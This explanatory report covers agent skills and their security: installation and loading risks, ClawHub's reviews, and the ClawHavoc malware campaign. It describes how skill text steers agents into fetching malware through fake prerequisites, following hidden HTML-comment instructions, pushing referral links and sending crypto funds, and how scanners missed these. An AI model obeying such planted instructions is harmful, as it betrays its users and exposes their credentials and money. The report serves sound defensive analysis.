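# Third-party skills for AI agents: autonomous invocation, installation risk, least privilege and allowlists

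## What an agent skill is and how it comes to run

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task with tools that let it read files, run commands or call online services, and uses the results to choose the next step. An agent skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with code, that the agent can load and follow. Companies write skills for their own staff, but anyone can publish one, and many people install skills written by strangers. The agent follows these instructions on the user's computer, often with all of the user's permissions, and in many products it can start using a skill without the user naming it.

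Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced the format on 16 October 2025. In *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), its engineers compared writing a skill to preparing an onboarding guide for a new hire. Anthropic released the specification as an open standard that December and later handed it to the Agentic AI Foundation, which is under the Linux Foundation. In June 2026, Agent Skills, the project that publishes the standard, listed 37 products that support it, including OpenAI Codex, Gemini CLI, Cursor and GitHub Copilot.

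The number of skills has grown too. In December 2025, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces for *Agent Skills in the Wild*. Later in 2026, Li, Wu and colleagues, in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, put the number of packages on community marketplaces in the hundreds of thousands. Such totals tend to be inflated. Liu and colleagues kept only 31,132 skills after removing duplicates, near-empty files, non-English skills and entries whose repositories no longer existed.

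### The folder

Take an invented skill called `meeting-notes`. Its author is honest, and its only job is to turn a transcript into a summary. The one file it must contain is SKILL.md, which might read:

```
---
name: meeting-notes
description: Summarises meeting transcripts. Use when the user
  shares a transcript or asks for minutes.
---
1. Read the transcript the user names.
2. Run scripts/clean.py to strip the timestamps.
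3. List decisions first, then action items with an owner for each.
4. Save the result as summary.md, using assets/template.md.
```

The lines between the dashes are metadata. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires two fields, a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024 characters that covers what the skill does and when to use it. The author can write anything below the metadata, in any format. The folder can also hold scripts, reference documents and templates.

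An optional and experimental field, `allowed-tools`, lists tools that the skill's author wants pre-approved. The standard does not require products to follow it. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, applies the list, while Anthropic's toolkit for building agents ignores it. Nothing checks whether a skill's instructions go beyond its description. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called the specification "deliciously tiny" and "quite heavily under-specified". Its brevity probably helped the format spread, but it leaves most security decisions to whoever builds the agent.

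### Installation

The author of `meeting-notes` uploads the folder to a registry or puts it in a public code repository. According to Li and colleagues, the major community marketplaces require no security review before publication, though some registries, such as ClawHub, rate skills for risk. To install the skill, a user runs a tool such as the skills.sh registry's command-line installer, which puts the folder where the agent looks for skills.

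Installation is the first moment of risk, and the decision to install normally falls to the user or to an administrator who sets up skills for a whole organisation. That person judges the skill by its description and whatever else they choose to read. Anthropic advises users to install skills only from trusted sources and to audit anything else thoroughly, paying particular attention to bundled code and to instructions that connect to outside addresses. Auditing `meeting-notes` means reading four lines and a short script, but auditing a large skill can take far longer, and most users will presumably skip it. Some platforms also support an install specification, the part of the metadata that tells the platform which software to download or set up, so outside code can reach the machine before the agent has opened the instructions.

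A skill can also arrive without anyone choosing it. Many agents scan the project folder they are working in, so they find any skills in a repository the user has just downloaded. The Agent Skills guide for product makers suggests loading these skills only after the user has marked the project as trusted. The guide also gives project skills precedence over the user's own when two share a name. If a repository had its own `meeting-notes` skill, the agent would use it instead of the one the user had vetted. The guide recommends logging a warning when this happens.

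### Loading

A skill loads in stages. When a session starts, the product gives the model the name and description of every available skill, usually in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's first message. Each skill's entry takes up about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). When the user asks for minutes of Tuesday's call, the model compares the request with the descriptions, judges `meeting-notes` relevant and opens its SKILL.md. The full text enters the context, the text the model works from, only at this point. Agent Skills recommends keeping it under 5,000 tokens. The template and the script stay on disk until the instructions call for them. Loading in stages means that an agent with twenty skills doesn't need all twenty sets of instructions in its context for every conversation.

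Li and colleagues write the selection step as a function r(q, m), where q is the user's request and m is the skill's name and description. The agent loads the skill if r = 1 and skips it if r = 0. In most products, the model computes r by reading q and m, not by applying a keyword rule. The skill's author writes m, and can word it so that the agent loads the skill for more requests than it should. Li and colleagues also say that an attacker controls both q and m, which seems too strong, because q still comes from the user.

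When the model makes this choice itself, it is called autonomous invocation. Alternatively, the user can type a command, such as `/meeting-notes`. The product intercepts the command, looks up the skill and inserts its text, so the user chooses which skill runs and when. Products can let a skill's author turn off autonomous invocation with a flag in the skill, and the guide advises leaving such skills out of the list the model sees.

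When a user runs a skill by typing a command, the user chooses the skill instead of the model. If someone has tampered with that skill, the command still loads the tampered text.

Loading a skill is the second moment of risk, and under autonomous invocation the model decides whether to do it. A product that loads skills through a dedicated tool can ask the user for consent first. In the simplest design, the model opens SKILL.md with its ordinary file-reading tool, and the user may not be asked. Loading changes nothing on disk, but the skill's text influences the agent's behavior from then on. Agent Skills describes loaded instructions as "durable behavioral guidance" and advises product makers to keep them when trimming older messages from a long conversation, so harmful instructions would be kept too.

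### Execution

At this third moment, the agent reads the transcript, runs `clean.py` and writes `summary.md`. The model decides each step, within the limits the product sets and with any user confirmations the product requires. The agent can run the script without reading it, and then only the output enters the context. If `clean.py` also sent the transcript to an outside server, the agent would get back a clean transcript and no sign that a copy had been sent.

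A skill can be dangerous even without the script, because its instructions can act like code. An agent has a shell (a program that executes typed commands), access to files, and often the passwords and keys that the user's other programs have stored in those files. The skill format depends on the shell and file access. Willison quotes Barry Zhang, one of the format's developers at Anthropic, on the realisation that "bash + filesystem were all we needed" (bash is a common shell). Suppose someone adds a line to SKILL.md telling the agent to first download a helper from a given address and run it. Although the line is plain English, an agent that takes it as guidance will write the commands and execute them.

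Databases once had a similar problem, and programmers largely solved it by sending commands and data through separate channels, so that data can never turn into a command. In a March 2026 article, the software company Red Hat pointed out that language models have no comparable control. Instructions and data reach the model as one stream of text. Skills make the problem harder to solve, because a filter that looks for instructions where they don't belong is of little use when the whole file is supposed to be instructions.

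How reliably a model obeys a skill is less clear. Li and colleagues hold that a loaded skill has the authority of an operator, the party that deploys the agent, and that the model is not designed to let a user's later messages override it. The Agent Skills guide is less definite about this authority. In the simplest design, the model receives the skill's text as the result of an ordinary file read. Li and colleagues note that models differ in how they respond to the same attack. Skills are therefore not fully comparable to code, because a model may refuse a harmful instruction, while a computer executes a harmful line every time.

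Liu and colleagues ran an automated detector over their 31,132 skills and found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them. They count careless flaws as well as malicious ones, and manual labels confirmed 86.7% of the detector's positive findings. The odds of a vulnerability were 2.12 times as high for skills with scripts as for instruction-only skills, but leaving out scripts does not make a skill safe.

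The damage a harmful step can do depends on where it runs. A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits the files, network addresses and credentials a program can use, so it should also limit the damage from a hostile skill. Li and colleagues observe that the same SKILL.md runs in a sandbox when a developer uses it through Anthropic's online interface, but with the full privileges of the local machine under Claude Code, where isolation is optional. Any claim about what skills can do therefore applies to a particular product and its settings.

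### Update and removal

A month later the author publishes a new version of `meeting-notes` with a better template. The user approved only the old text, so in principle someone should review the new one. Li and colleagues found that the format ties approval to a skill's identity, not its content, so a changed version inherits the old approval. A product that rereads SKILL.md at each activation will pick up edits mid-session. Red Hat recommends reviewing the code of every new version and warns that automatic upgrades can bring in malicious code even if the first version was harmless.

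Pinning means tying an approved skill to one exact version, usually by a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The product checks the hash before it installs or loads the skill, and rejects a copy that doesn't match. The publisher could supply the hashes. *Agent Skills Discovery*, from specification.website, describes a draft convention, led by the internet company Cloudflare, in which a website lists its skills in an index with a hash for each. But a hash covers only the files it was computed from. If `meeting-notes` fetched its template from a web page at each run, the page could change while the hash stayed the same.

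Persistence is a skill's ability to keep affecting the agent or the computer in later sessions. These effects can continue after the user deletes the skill, for instance when it has changed a file that the agent will read again. Many agents load standing instructions at startup from files named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. A skill with write access can add a line to one of these files, and the agent would keep following that line after the skill's own folder was deleted. Removing a skill from a registry does even less, because copies remain on users' machines and in other repositories.

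### Least privilege and default denial

Two old principles of computer security apply here. The first, least privilege, is that a program should get only the permissions its task needs. Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, a note on the security of an early shared operating system, credited the idea to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, made it a general design principle for users as well as programs.

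The second principle is default denial, which Saltzer and Schroeder called "fail-safe defaults" and traced to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965. The system refuses access unless a rule permits it. Saltzer and Schroeder thought that granting access unless a rule forbids it was the wrong psychological basis for a secure system, because designers should have to justify access rather than its refusal. Mistakes are also safer and easier to notice under default denial, because a missing permission blocks something harmless and somebody complains. A missing prohibition lets something harmful through and may go unnoticed for months.

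An allowlist specifies what users may install or run, and the system denies everything else by default. Its entries can be skills, commands or network addresses.

Least privilege is harder to apply to a skill because, in practice, approving one covers everything the agent can do on the machine, in every later session. Li and colleagues call this full set of actions A, and the actions that the skill declares D. For `meeting-notes`, D is small: read a transcript, run one script, write one file. Least privilege would confine the skill to roughly those actions, but D is only a description. Li and colleagues call the difference between A and D the consent gap. Liu and colleagues describe a demonstration of this gap from December 2025, in which security researchers at Cato CTRL built a skill that was presented as a GIF maker but downloaded and ran ransomware.

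ChatGPT Plugins, an earlier OpenAI feature (2023–24) unrelated to the skill bundles now called plugins, could perform only the operations listed in a manifest, and their code ran on the provider's servers. Developers found them laborious to write and too limited for procedures with many steps, and few people used them. OpenAI shut them down in April 2024. Skills are more flexible partly because they are not limited to a declared list of operations.

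An allowlist does not restore least privilege. If a company allows only the `meeting-notes` skill, that skill may still be able to read every file that the user can read. Saltzer and Schroeder use "principal" to mean the entity to which a system grants authorisations. The agent skills standard does not make a skill a separate principal. The skill acts as the user, so it cannot be given narrower rights unless the product treats it as a principal of its own.

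## How ClawHub rates skills with and without an installer

ClawHub is the public registry for OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers, usually with access to their files and shell. In spring 2026 ClawHub published an automated review of each skill, and these reviews repeatedly rated skills with no installer and no code as the lowest risk to install. The rating is largely accurate about installation, but it is a poor guide to what the agent will do once it opens the skill.

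### The review form

ClawHub had a small language model, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, review each skill's files, metadata and declared behavior and fill in a form. At the top stood a verdict such as "benign" or "suspicious", a confidence level and some advice for the user. Below these came five dimensions, each marked "ok", "note" or "concern":

- Purpose and capability: whether the name and description match what the package contains and requires.
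- Instruction scope: what the text tells the agent to read, run or send, and whether the skill's purpose calls for it.
- Install mechanism: whether installing the skill brings other software onto the machine, and from where.
- Credentials: which keys, passwords and environment variables (settings that programs read, often including keys) the skill needs.
- Persistence and privilege: whether the skill stays active, or changes the agent or other skills.

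For the install mechanism dimension, ClawHub considered a skill safest if it had no install specification and no code. It explained in one review that no installer writes anything to disk. Installing only a folder of text avoids the risk that an installer can bring in programs no reviewer of the skill has seen. The low risk rating therefore fits the moment of installation, and the other dimensions have to cover loading and execution. In another review, however, ClawHub called the same arrangement "the lowest-risk model for an OpenClaw skill", which reads like a judgement of the whole skill rather than just its installation.

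ClawHub treated autonomous invocation as normal because it is OpenClaw's default. Authors can switch it off, but few have a reason to, so a form that penalized it would presumably have marked down nearly every skill in the registry. ClawHub wrote in one review that autonomous invocation was "not by itself a red flag". ClawHub's *Skill Guard* (2026), a review of a text-only skill, qualifies this by saying that autonomous invocation "increases blast radius if combined with other risky properties". Blast radius means how much damage something can do if it goes wrong. If a skill downloads a program, for instance, it matters whether the user asked for that skill or the model opened it halfway through another task.

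### The "always" flag

Many of the reviews count it in a skill's favour that its `always` setting is false. ClawHub described skills that set it to true as "force-included", which suggests something close to permanent control over the agent.

OpenClaw's *Skills* describes a narrower effect. A skill's author can require a certain operating system, installed programs, environment variables or settings. OpenClaw checks these requirements when it loads skills and leaves any skill that fails out of the list in the system prompt. Setting `always` to true makes OpenClaw include the skill without checking them. *Skills* does not describe the flag as giving the skill extra permissions, putting its full text in the prompt or making the agent follow it on every turn. A skill that declares no requirements is eligible anyway unless the user disables it, so the flag should change nothing for `meeting-notes`.

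Elsewhere, OpenClaw's documentation describes a skill with the flag as "always active (no explicit install needed)". If that means the skill can be active without the user deciding to install it, ClawHub had good reason to single the flag out. But it may only mean that the skill needs no further setup. The account of the loading checks is more detailed than this description and is probably the better guide.

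On either reading, a skill can persist without the `always` flag. ClawHub's *SecureClaw* (2026) covers a security tool that does not set the flag and has no remote installer. Its local scripts add entries to files that the agent reads in later sessions, including SOUL.md, which holds the agent's standing instructions. The uninstall script warns that it will not remove the additions to SOUL.md. ClawHub found the edits consistent with the tool's stated purpose of protecting the agent against attack, but still marked persistence as a concern and rated the skill "suspicious".

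### Three reviews compared

Three more ClawHub reviews cover skills without a declared installer. All three skills are security tools that inspect other skills, and ClawHub found each one plausible as such a tool.

The *Skill Guard* review, dated 8 April 2026, covers a text-only skill, the lowest-risk kind to install. The skill tells the agent to compare another skill's files with a catalogue of threats. ClawHub rated it benign with high confidence and marked its install mechanism "ok". The instruction scope got a "note" because the agent has to read every file under a given folder and could read far more than one skill if it started in the wrong place. Persistence also got a "note". According to its README, the skill runs automatically whenever Claude is about to load another skill, but nothing in the package could make that happen, so a user might rely on a check that never runs. ClawHub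 advised users to start the skill manually, name the target folder and run it with least privilege. For more assurance, it suggested using an agent account with no access to personal keys.

ClawHub's *ClawProof Security Scanner* (2026), dated 21 February, covers a skill that ClawHub also called instruction-only and benign. The skill has the user run a scanner with `npx`, which downloads a package from npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages, and runs it immediately. ClawHub marked the install mechanism "note" and described this as a common pattern with the usual risk of third-party code. It advised users to check the package's name and publisher and to consider pinning a version they had vetted. Users can read the skill's text, but the scanner itself is on npm, and its publisher can release a new version without changing the skill.

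The third skill also declares no installer, but its package contains a Python scanner and a hook, a script that the platform runs automatically at a set event. ClawHub's *skill scan and detect risk* (2026), dated 12 March, rates the install mechanism "ok" because nothing comes from an outside address, but lists instruction scope and persistence as concerns. If the platform loads hooks, this one would run a second script at the start of each session and append its output to the agent's system prompt. That second script was missing from the package, and SKILL.md described automatic checking as planned but not yet built. This looks like unfinished work, but it would still be risky on a user's machine because anyone able to add the missing file later could write into the system prompt. ClawHub rated the skill "suspicious" with medium confidence and suggested keeping the scanner and disabling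 the hook.

For installation alone, ClawHub rated the skill with the hook better than the skill that used `npx`, although the hook could influence the agent in every session, even if the agent had not opened the skill. ClawHub caught this problem under other dimensions. It also used "instruction-only" loosely, applying the term to the third skill's installation although that package contained two programs. In the strict sense, only the first of these skills is instruction-only.

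### How the form has changed

By May 2026 ClawHub had dropped the five dimensions. ClawHub's *Openclaw Sec* (2026), a review from 1 May, sorts its findings into abnormal behavior control, permission boundary and sensitive data protection. Each finding has a severity, an explanation of what it means for the user and a recommendation. ClawHub stated in the review that its review system, ClawScan, does not execute the skill. ClawHub also held the skill for human review because it contained phrases typical of prompt injection (text written to override a model's instructions), although the reviewing model had classified it as benign. Security tools often contain such phrases as examples of what to detect. The same check had flagged the first two skills above.

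ClawHub then stopped relying on a single small model. According to OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026), its production setup in July combined Nvidia's scanner, SkillSpector, with a fixed set of text rules. A larger model, GPT-5.5, then assessed the results. Scanners can disagree about the same skill. In one of OpenClaw's examples, Cisco's scanner found nothing wrong with a demonstration skill that prints every environment variable, while SkillSpector advised caution. ClawHub has since added A.I.G, a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent.

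OpenClaw's *Security Audits* describes the current format. Each skill gets a status (Pass, Review, Warn or Malicious) and a separate risk level (low, medium or high). The risk level describes how much power the skill has when used as intended, and the status indicates how the user should respond. A skill that publishes posts on the user's behalf might get Review with medium risk even if no one suspects its author. OpenClaw still examines install instructions but no longer lists a separate mark for them. Its main test is coherence, meaning whether the skill's name, metadata, requested access and contents match what a user would reasonably expect. The new format avoids suggesting that a skill is low-risk because it has no installer, but the audit is still based on the package as the author submitted it.

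### Five types of skill

Whether a skill has an installer is too coarse a distinction, because code can reach the machine in other ways. The table separates five types. "Outside code" means code that is not in the skill's own folder.

| Type | What a reviewer can see | When outside code runs | What can change later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | All of it, in the raw file | Never, if the agent keeps to the text | Nothing, until someone changes the skill's files |
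| Text that directs the agent to fetch code | The command and the name or address of the code, but not the code itself | When the agent follows the instruction, possibly at every use | The code, unless the command fixes an exact version |
| Bundled scripts | The text and the scripts, but not any packages the scripts download | Only if a script downloads some | The skill's files, and any packages without a fixed version |
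| Declared installer | The package name or download address, in the metadata | During setup, and whenever the skill uses the installed program | The package or file, before each new installation or update |
| Text that fetches remote content at each use | The address and what the agent should do with the reply, but not future replies | Only if the reply contains code or commands and the agent runs them | Everything at the address, at any time |

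Even a text-only skill can do lasting damage, because the agent has tools to carry out its instructions. ClawHub reviewed one text-only skill that had the "lowest install risk" but included instructions to edit OpenClaw's configuration file. Among other changes, the skill could loosen one of the user's restrictions on skills by adding entries to `allowBundled`, an allowlist that determines which of the skills shipped with OpenClaw the agent may use.

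A skill's text can also lead an agent to outside code by accident. ClawHub described a skill that told the agent to run `evaluate.js`, a program missing from the package. The reviewing model flagged the risk that an agent might write the program itself or download it. If the author simply forgot to include the file, that mistake would have moved the skill from the first type to the second.

The second and fourth types can install the same package, but the declared installer is in some ways safer. OpenClaw's install specifications can name packages from several package managers, including Homebrew and npm, or give a direct download address. They have a fixed place in the metadata, so a scanner can find them without interpreting prose. OpenClaw also lets the agent's operator set an install policy, a local program that must approve each installation. The policy covers declared installers, and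 OpenClaw refuses the installation if the program gives no valid answer. The cases OpenClaw lists for this policy do not include commands that the agent runs because it read them in a skill's text. An `npx` command in SKILL.md would therefore probably bypass the policy, and only the controls on the agent's shell could stop it. Attackers used the same route on ClawHub in early 2026, presenting malicious downloads as setup steps.

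A skill can belong to several types at once. ClawHub's *Agent Audit Scanner* (2026) covers a skill whose bundled scripts install and run a package from PyPI, the public registry for Python. A reviewer who reads all of those scripts still hasn't seen the package's code. The hardening tool that edits SOUL.md also bundles scripts, one of which fetches a list of security advisories from a website by default.

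The fifth type often involves no outside code. For example, an agent may fetch a price list each time it uses the skill. The list is only data, but the model may treat it as instructions, so whoever controls the address can influence the agent long after the review. An ordinary link to a documentation page can create the same problem if someone replaces the page.

### Are skills without scripts safer?

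A study that Liu and colleagues published in January 2026 allows a rough test because it compares skills with and without bundled scripts. They first ran two automated tools over 31,132 skills. One searched instructions and scripts for risky patterns, such as a request to a fixed web address or a command that runs with administrator rights. The other looked for hidden or manipulative text, among other things. At least one tool flagged 12,847 skills. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then read each flagged skill and classified the finding as a real vulnerability or a false alarm. This left 8,126 skills, the 26.1% that the study reports as vulnerable. To check the detector, two researchers labelled 200 skills by hand. The detector found 82.5% of the skills they considered vulnerable.

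Much of the 26.1% comes from carelessness. About half of the flagged skills had only low-severity problems, such as a dependency not pinned to a specific version. Skills with high-severity patterns, which Liu and colleagues regard as likely malicious, made up 5.2% of all the skills studied. When they examined the 87 riskiest skills by hand, they found clear signs of malice in 23.

The detector flagged 40.6% of skills with scripts and 24.2% of skills without them, so skills with scripts were about 1.7 times as likely to be flagged. The abstract's phrase "2.12× more likely" overstates the gap because it is based on the odds ratio. Skills without scripts made up 88.5% of all the skills and roughly 6,700 of the 8,126 that were flagged, so a company that banned every skill with a script would have avoided fewer than a fifth of the flagged skills.

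The most important limit on this comparison is that the study counts any skill without bundled scripts as "instruction-only". That includes text-only skills and both types whose instructions involve fetching something from outside. The study does not separate these types, so the 24.2% could come mostly from skills that download code. If so, strictly text-only skills would be much safer than the figure implies.

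The detector probably also finds vulnerabilities in code better than in prose, which would make skills without scripts look safer than they are. It identified prompt injection in only 0.7% of skills, and Liu and colleagues accept that such text is hard to detect. Some of the vulnerable skills it missed in the hand-labelled sample described harmful actions in innocuous language. Length may matter too, since longer skills had more vulnerabilities and skills with scripts may be longer. However, the figures for length are hard to use. Liu and colleagues give vulnerability rates of 44.5% for skills over 500 lines and 27.3% for the rest, but both exceed the 26.1% for all skills, so the three figures cannot describe the same set of skills.

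The detector inspected the skills' files without running them. In a follow-up, Liu and colleagues ran 25 skills that it had flagged with high confidence, and 72% of them behaved in an exploitable way. The format was only two months old at the time. The study also left out 7,353 skills because their repositories had disappeared, and some of those skills may have been malicious.

In one of their cases, a code-review assistant with 312 stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site, contained hidden instructions for the agent to approve any code marked as exempt from security checks. This part of the attack needed only text, with no script, download or network connection. The instructions were in HTML comments, which are visible in the raw file but not on the formatted page.

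### Financial abuse without conventional malware

Unit 42, the threat-research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied ClawHub from February to May 2026 and found five harmful skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Three delivered malware or were built to hide it from scanners. The other two, money-radar and letssendit, used the agent's own actions to make money for their operators. Unit 42 reports that all five passed the detection tools in use at the time. After Unit 42 reported the skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts.

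The money-radar skill was presented as an adviser on overseas financial products for users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Its first instruction, each time the agent used it, was to download a list of about 60 products from a website. Every product had a referral link, which credits whoever brings in the customer, and the skill's instructions required the agent to always use that link. Users who asked for a comparison of brokers therefore got sales promotion that looked like neutral advice. The operator could change the products and links at any time by editing the list, without releasing a new version of the skill.

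This is a clear example of the fifth type. The fetch made sense for a skill that compares financial products, so a reviewer who checked only whether the skill's behavior matched its purpose could have accepted it. The instruction to use the referral links was a clearer warning, and it was in the skill's text. Pinning the skill would have kept that instruction from changing, but the fetched list could still have changed.

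The letssendit skill enrolled agents in a cryptocurrency scheme. Agents on many machines followed its instructions and sent funds to the operator's wallet. Once enough agents had joined, the operator would buy a new token at its lowest price, before allocating any to the agents, and then launch it publicly. Outside buyers could mistake the agents' coordinated activity for real demand, and the operator could sell to them as the price rose. Unit 42 calls this fraud, but does not report the number of victims or the amount lost for either skill.

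A malware scanner can find little in either skill, because an agent with access to a wallet can make a harmful payment with the same tools it uses for legitimate ones, and a recommendation is only text. Neither skill is strictly text-only, since money-radar depended on the remote list and letssendit on the operator's website and wallet. The two cases therefore don't refute the claim that text alone is the safest thing to install. But they do undermine the inference that a text-only skill is safe to use, because the harm came from instructions the agent followed with the user's authority.

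Unit 42 recommends reading a skill's files line by line and comparing the agent's network connections with those listed in the skill's documentation. Reading the files would have exposed the referral instruction, but comparing connections might have missed money-radar because its SKILL.md named the website it contacted.

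## The ClawHavoc malware campaign on ClawHub, 2026

In late January 2026, a handful of accounts uploaded hundreds of skills to ClawHub that directed users and their agents to malware on other websites. The directions were in the skills' text, and most of the skills contained almost no code. The security company Koi (2026) disclosed the campaign on 1 February and named it ClawHavoc.

### How the skills reached ClawHub

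Anyone with a GitHub account at least one week old could publish on ClawHub. Li and colleagues point out that a submission needed only a SKILL.md file and that the registry did not verify publishers' identities, so an attacker spent only time on each attempt. OpenClaw had also become popular within days and changed its name twice that month, which made official tools harder to tell from imitations.

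Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc* (2026), a report by the emergency response team of a Chinese security company, dates the first malicious skill to 27 January. It was a supposed trading bot for the prediction market Polymarket. Three more followed over the next two days. On 31 January, seven accounts published 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from one account, hightower6eu.

Koi researcher Oren Yomtov found the campaign by auditing every skill in the registry with the help of his own OpenClaw agent. He checked each finding himself. Of the 2,857 skills, 341 were malicious, and 335 of those used nearly identical tactics.

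The attackers published many copies of a few kinds of skill, often changing only a few random characters at the end of the name. About half of the skills in Koi's breakdown were for cryptocurrency traders or Polymarket users. Another 57 offered to summarise or download YouTube videos or fetch their thumbnails, and 17 claimed to connect the agent to Gmail and other Google services. Another 28 posed as automatic updaters, and 29 had names close to that of ClawHub's own command-line tool, to catch users who mistyped it. According to Li and colleagues, the attackers also inflated download counts and ratings so that their skills appeared above legitimate ones.

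### The false prerequisite

A typical malicious skill came with 500 to 700 lines of professional-looking documentation, which Antiy CERT thinks the attackers generated with AI. Under a heading such as "Prerequisites", the attackers claimed that the skill would not work without a helper program, which was actually the malware.

The Windows instructions linked to a password-protected ZIP archive on GitHub. The attackers printed the password next to the link, but it still kept antivirus software from scanning the archive's contents.

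The macOS instructions led to a page on a text-sharing site with a command to paste into the Terminal. The command displayed an official-looking web address to reassure the reader, then decoded a scrambled string and ran the result, which fetched a script from the attackers' server. The script downloaded the malware, removed the security attributes that macOS attaches to downloaded files, and started it. Unit 42 notes that the text-sharing page let the attackers replace the malware without editing the published skill.

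Anyone who opened SKILL.md could see the instruction to download something, and many of the payloads were in plain text in the first paragraph. OpenSourceMalware, which reported the campaign at about the same time as Koi, found its first malicious skill within minutes of looking.

Antivirus engines did worse because they had so little to examine. VirusTotal checks files with dozens of these engines, and its *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes a supposed Yahoo Finance skill that none of them flagged as malicious. VirusTotal explained that "the malware is the workflow". Its language model, which reads the whole package for risky behavior, did identify the skill as a means of delivering malware. By 2 February it had classed all 314 skills it had analysed from hightower6eu as malicious.

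### What the attackers stole

Koi identified the macOS program as Atomic Stealer, which its developers rent to other criminals for $500 to $1,000 a month. It copies saved passwords, browser data, Telegram chats, the keys people use to log in to other computers, and data from more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. The Windows program could record keystrokes.

The security company Trend Micro analysed a variant of the macOS program that also took documents, Apple Notes and password databases. Trend Micro could not explain why this variant did not take `.env` files, where developers often keep their keys for AI services.

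Koi counted six malicious skills separately from the campaign. Three of them also had a false prerequisite, and their macOS command fetched the malware from the same server as ClawHavoc, so they may have been part of it. Two others contained working Polymarket search code with one harmful line at around line 180. When the agent ran a search, that line gave the attacker remote control of the computer. The last, rankaj, was a weather tool whose script sent the contents of OpenClaw's `.env` file to an outside address without downloading any further program.

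Deleting a skill could leave part of the attack running. Unit 42 found that some of the supposed updaters also registered a cron job, a command that the computer's own scheduler runs at set times. The scheduler doesn't depend on OpenClaw or on the skill's folder, so the job kept the connection to the attackers' server open after the user removed the skill. The attackers may have chosen the updater disguise because a job that runs regularly looks normal for an updater.

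Unit 42 does not say how many skills did this, and the variant Trend Micro analysed had no persistence of its own. But a stealer only needs to run once, because the attackers keep the passwords. Affected users therefore need to check for scheduled jobs and, as Antiy CERT advises, replace the credentials for every account connected to OpenClaw.

### Reconciling the counts

Published counts of malicious skills on ClawHub in early 2026 range from 49 to 1,184, largely because researchers counted different things at different times. The figures come from Koi, Antiy CERT, the security company Snyk, Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?*, and *ClawdPwned*, a study presented at a workshop of the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference.

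| Source | What it counted | Malicious | Skills examined | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, 1 February | Every skill then on ClawHub | 341 | 2,857 | 11.9% |
| Koi, 16 February | The same registry after two weeks of growth | 824 | Over 10,700 | About 7.7% |
| Antiy CERT, 5 February | Packages across the registry's upload history | 1,184 | Not given | Not given |
| Bitdefender, first week of February | A sample of skills | Not given | Not given | Around 17% |
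| Snyk | Skills with malicious instructions, confirmed by a person | 76 | 3,984 | 1.9% |
| *ClawdPwned* | Skills judged "likely malicious" | 49 | 2,556 | 1.9% |

The number of malicious skills more than doubled between Koi's two counts, but the registry nearly quadrupled, so the malicious share fell. Koi does not say how many of the 824 malicious skills belonged to ClawHavoc.

Antiy CERT's total of 1,184 packages is higher than Koi's later one, probably because it includes skills that ClawHub had already removed. It may also count several versions of one skill separately, whereas Snyk counted each skill once. Dividing the total by the number of skills listed on a given day therefore makes little sense. *SkillGate* (2026) describes the packages as roughly 20% of listed skills, but when Antiy CERT published its report, ClawHub had already removed most of them and listed 3,498 skills.

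Antiy CERT found that twelve accounts published all 1,184 packages, and that two of them published 1,067, or 90%. The total therefore mostly reflects how often a few accounts republished the same technique.

Bitdefender's 17% is hard to compare with other figures because the article does not give its sample size. The article separately uses "nearly 17%" for the share of malicious skills that posed as updaters or maintenance tools.

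Snyk and *ClawdPwned* both report 1.9%, far below Koi's first figure, although they examined a similar number of skills. They may have copied the registry before the mass upload of 31 January or after ClawHub began removing skills. Stricter criteria could also explain part of the gap.

Several of these companies have a commercial interest in the subject. Koi and Bitdefender each promote their own skill checker alongside their findings, and Unit 42's parent company now sells Koi's product. But several teams analysed the malware independently and identified it the same way, so the campaign itself is not in doubt.

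Antiy CERT found 60 malicious packages still online, with 14,285 downloads in total. These figures don't measure the number of victims, because someone could download a package without installing the fake prerequisite, and the attackers had inflated some download counts.

*ClawdPwned* also reports how the malicious skills worked. Fetch-and-execute patterns, in which a skill downloads a program and runs it, appeared in 69.6% of them. Disclosure of sensitive information appeared in 92.4%, and excessive agency, such as unauthorised payments, in 90.5%. One skill can fall into all three categories.

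The abstract seems to give these as percentages of the 49 malicious skills, but none matches a whole number out of 49. For fetch-and-execute, 34 skills would be 69.4% and 35 would be 71.4%. The smallest total that fits all three percentages is 158, so they may describe individual findings or a larger set of flagged skills. The percentages suggest that fetch-and-execute was common, but they don't show that about 34 of the 49 skills used it.

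### ClawHub's response

ClawHub at first relied on users and maintainers to catch malicious skills. OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, added a way for users to report skills, and ClawHub automatically hid any skill that three or more users had reported. By 3 February, maintainers had also removed malicious skills by hand. Antiy CERT considered the reporting feature necessary but far from sufficient. Users can report a skill only after noticing a problem, and the attackers had published hundreds of skills on 31 January alone.

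Trend Micro identified 39 skills with a false prerequisite. The skills were no longer on ClawHub, but their files were still in ClawHub's GitHub repository. Trend Micro also found the malicious skills on other sites, including skills.sh.

On 9 February, Underhill (2026) reported in *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace* that ClawHub had begun sending skills to VirusTotal for automated scanning. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub bundles each new skill into an archive and looks up the archive's hash in VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal has no analysis of that archive, ClawHub uploads it, and VirusTotal's language model reads the skill's instructions and any scripts they refer to.

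ClawHub automatically approves skills that the model judges benign, adds a warning to suspicious ones but keeps them available, and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It rescans all active skills daily. OpenClaw cautioned that scanning was "not a silver bullet", because harmful instructions in plain language do not match any virus signature. The language model can recognise such instructions, but Trend Micro found a skill that VirusTotal had labelled benign even though it had a false prerequisite.

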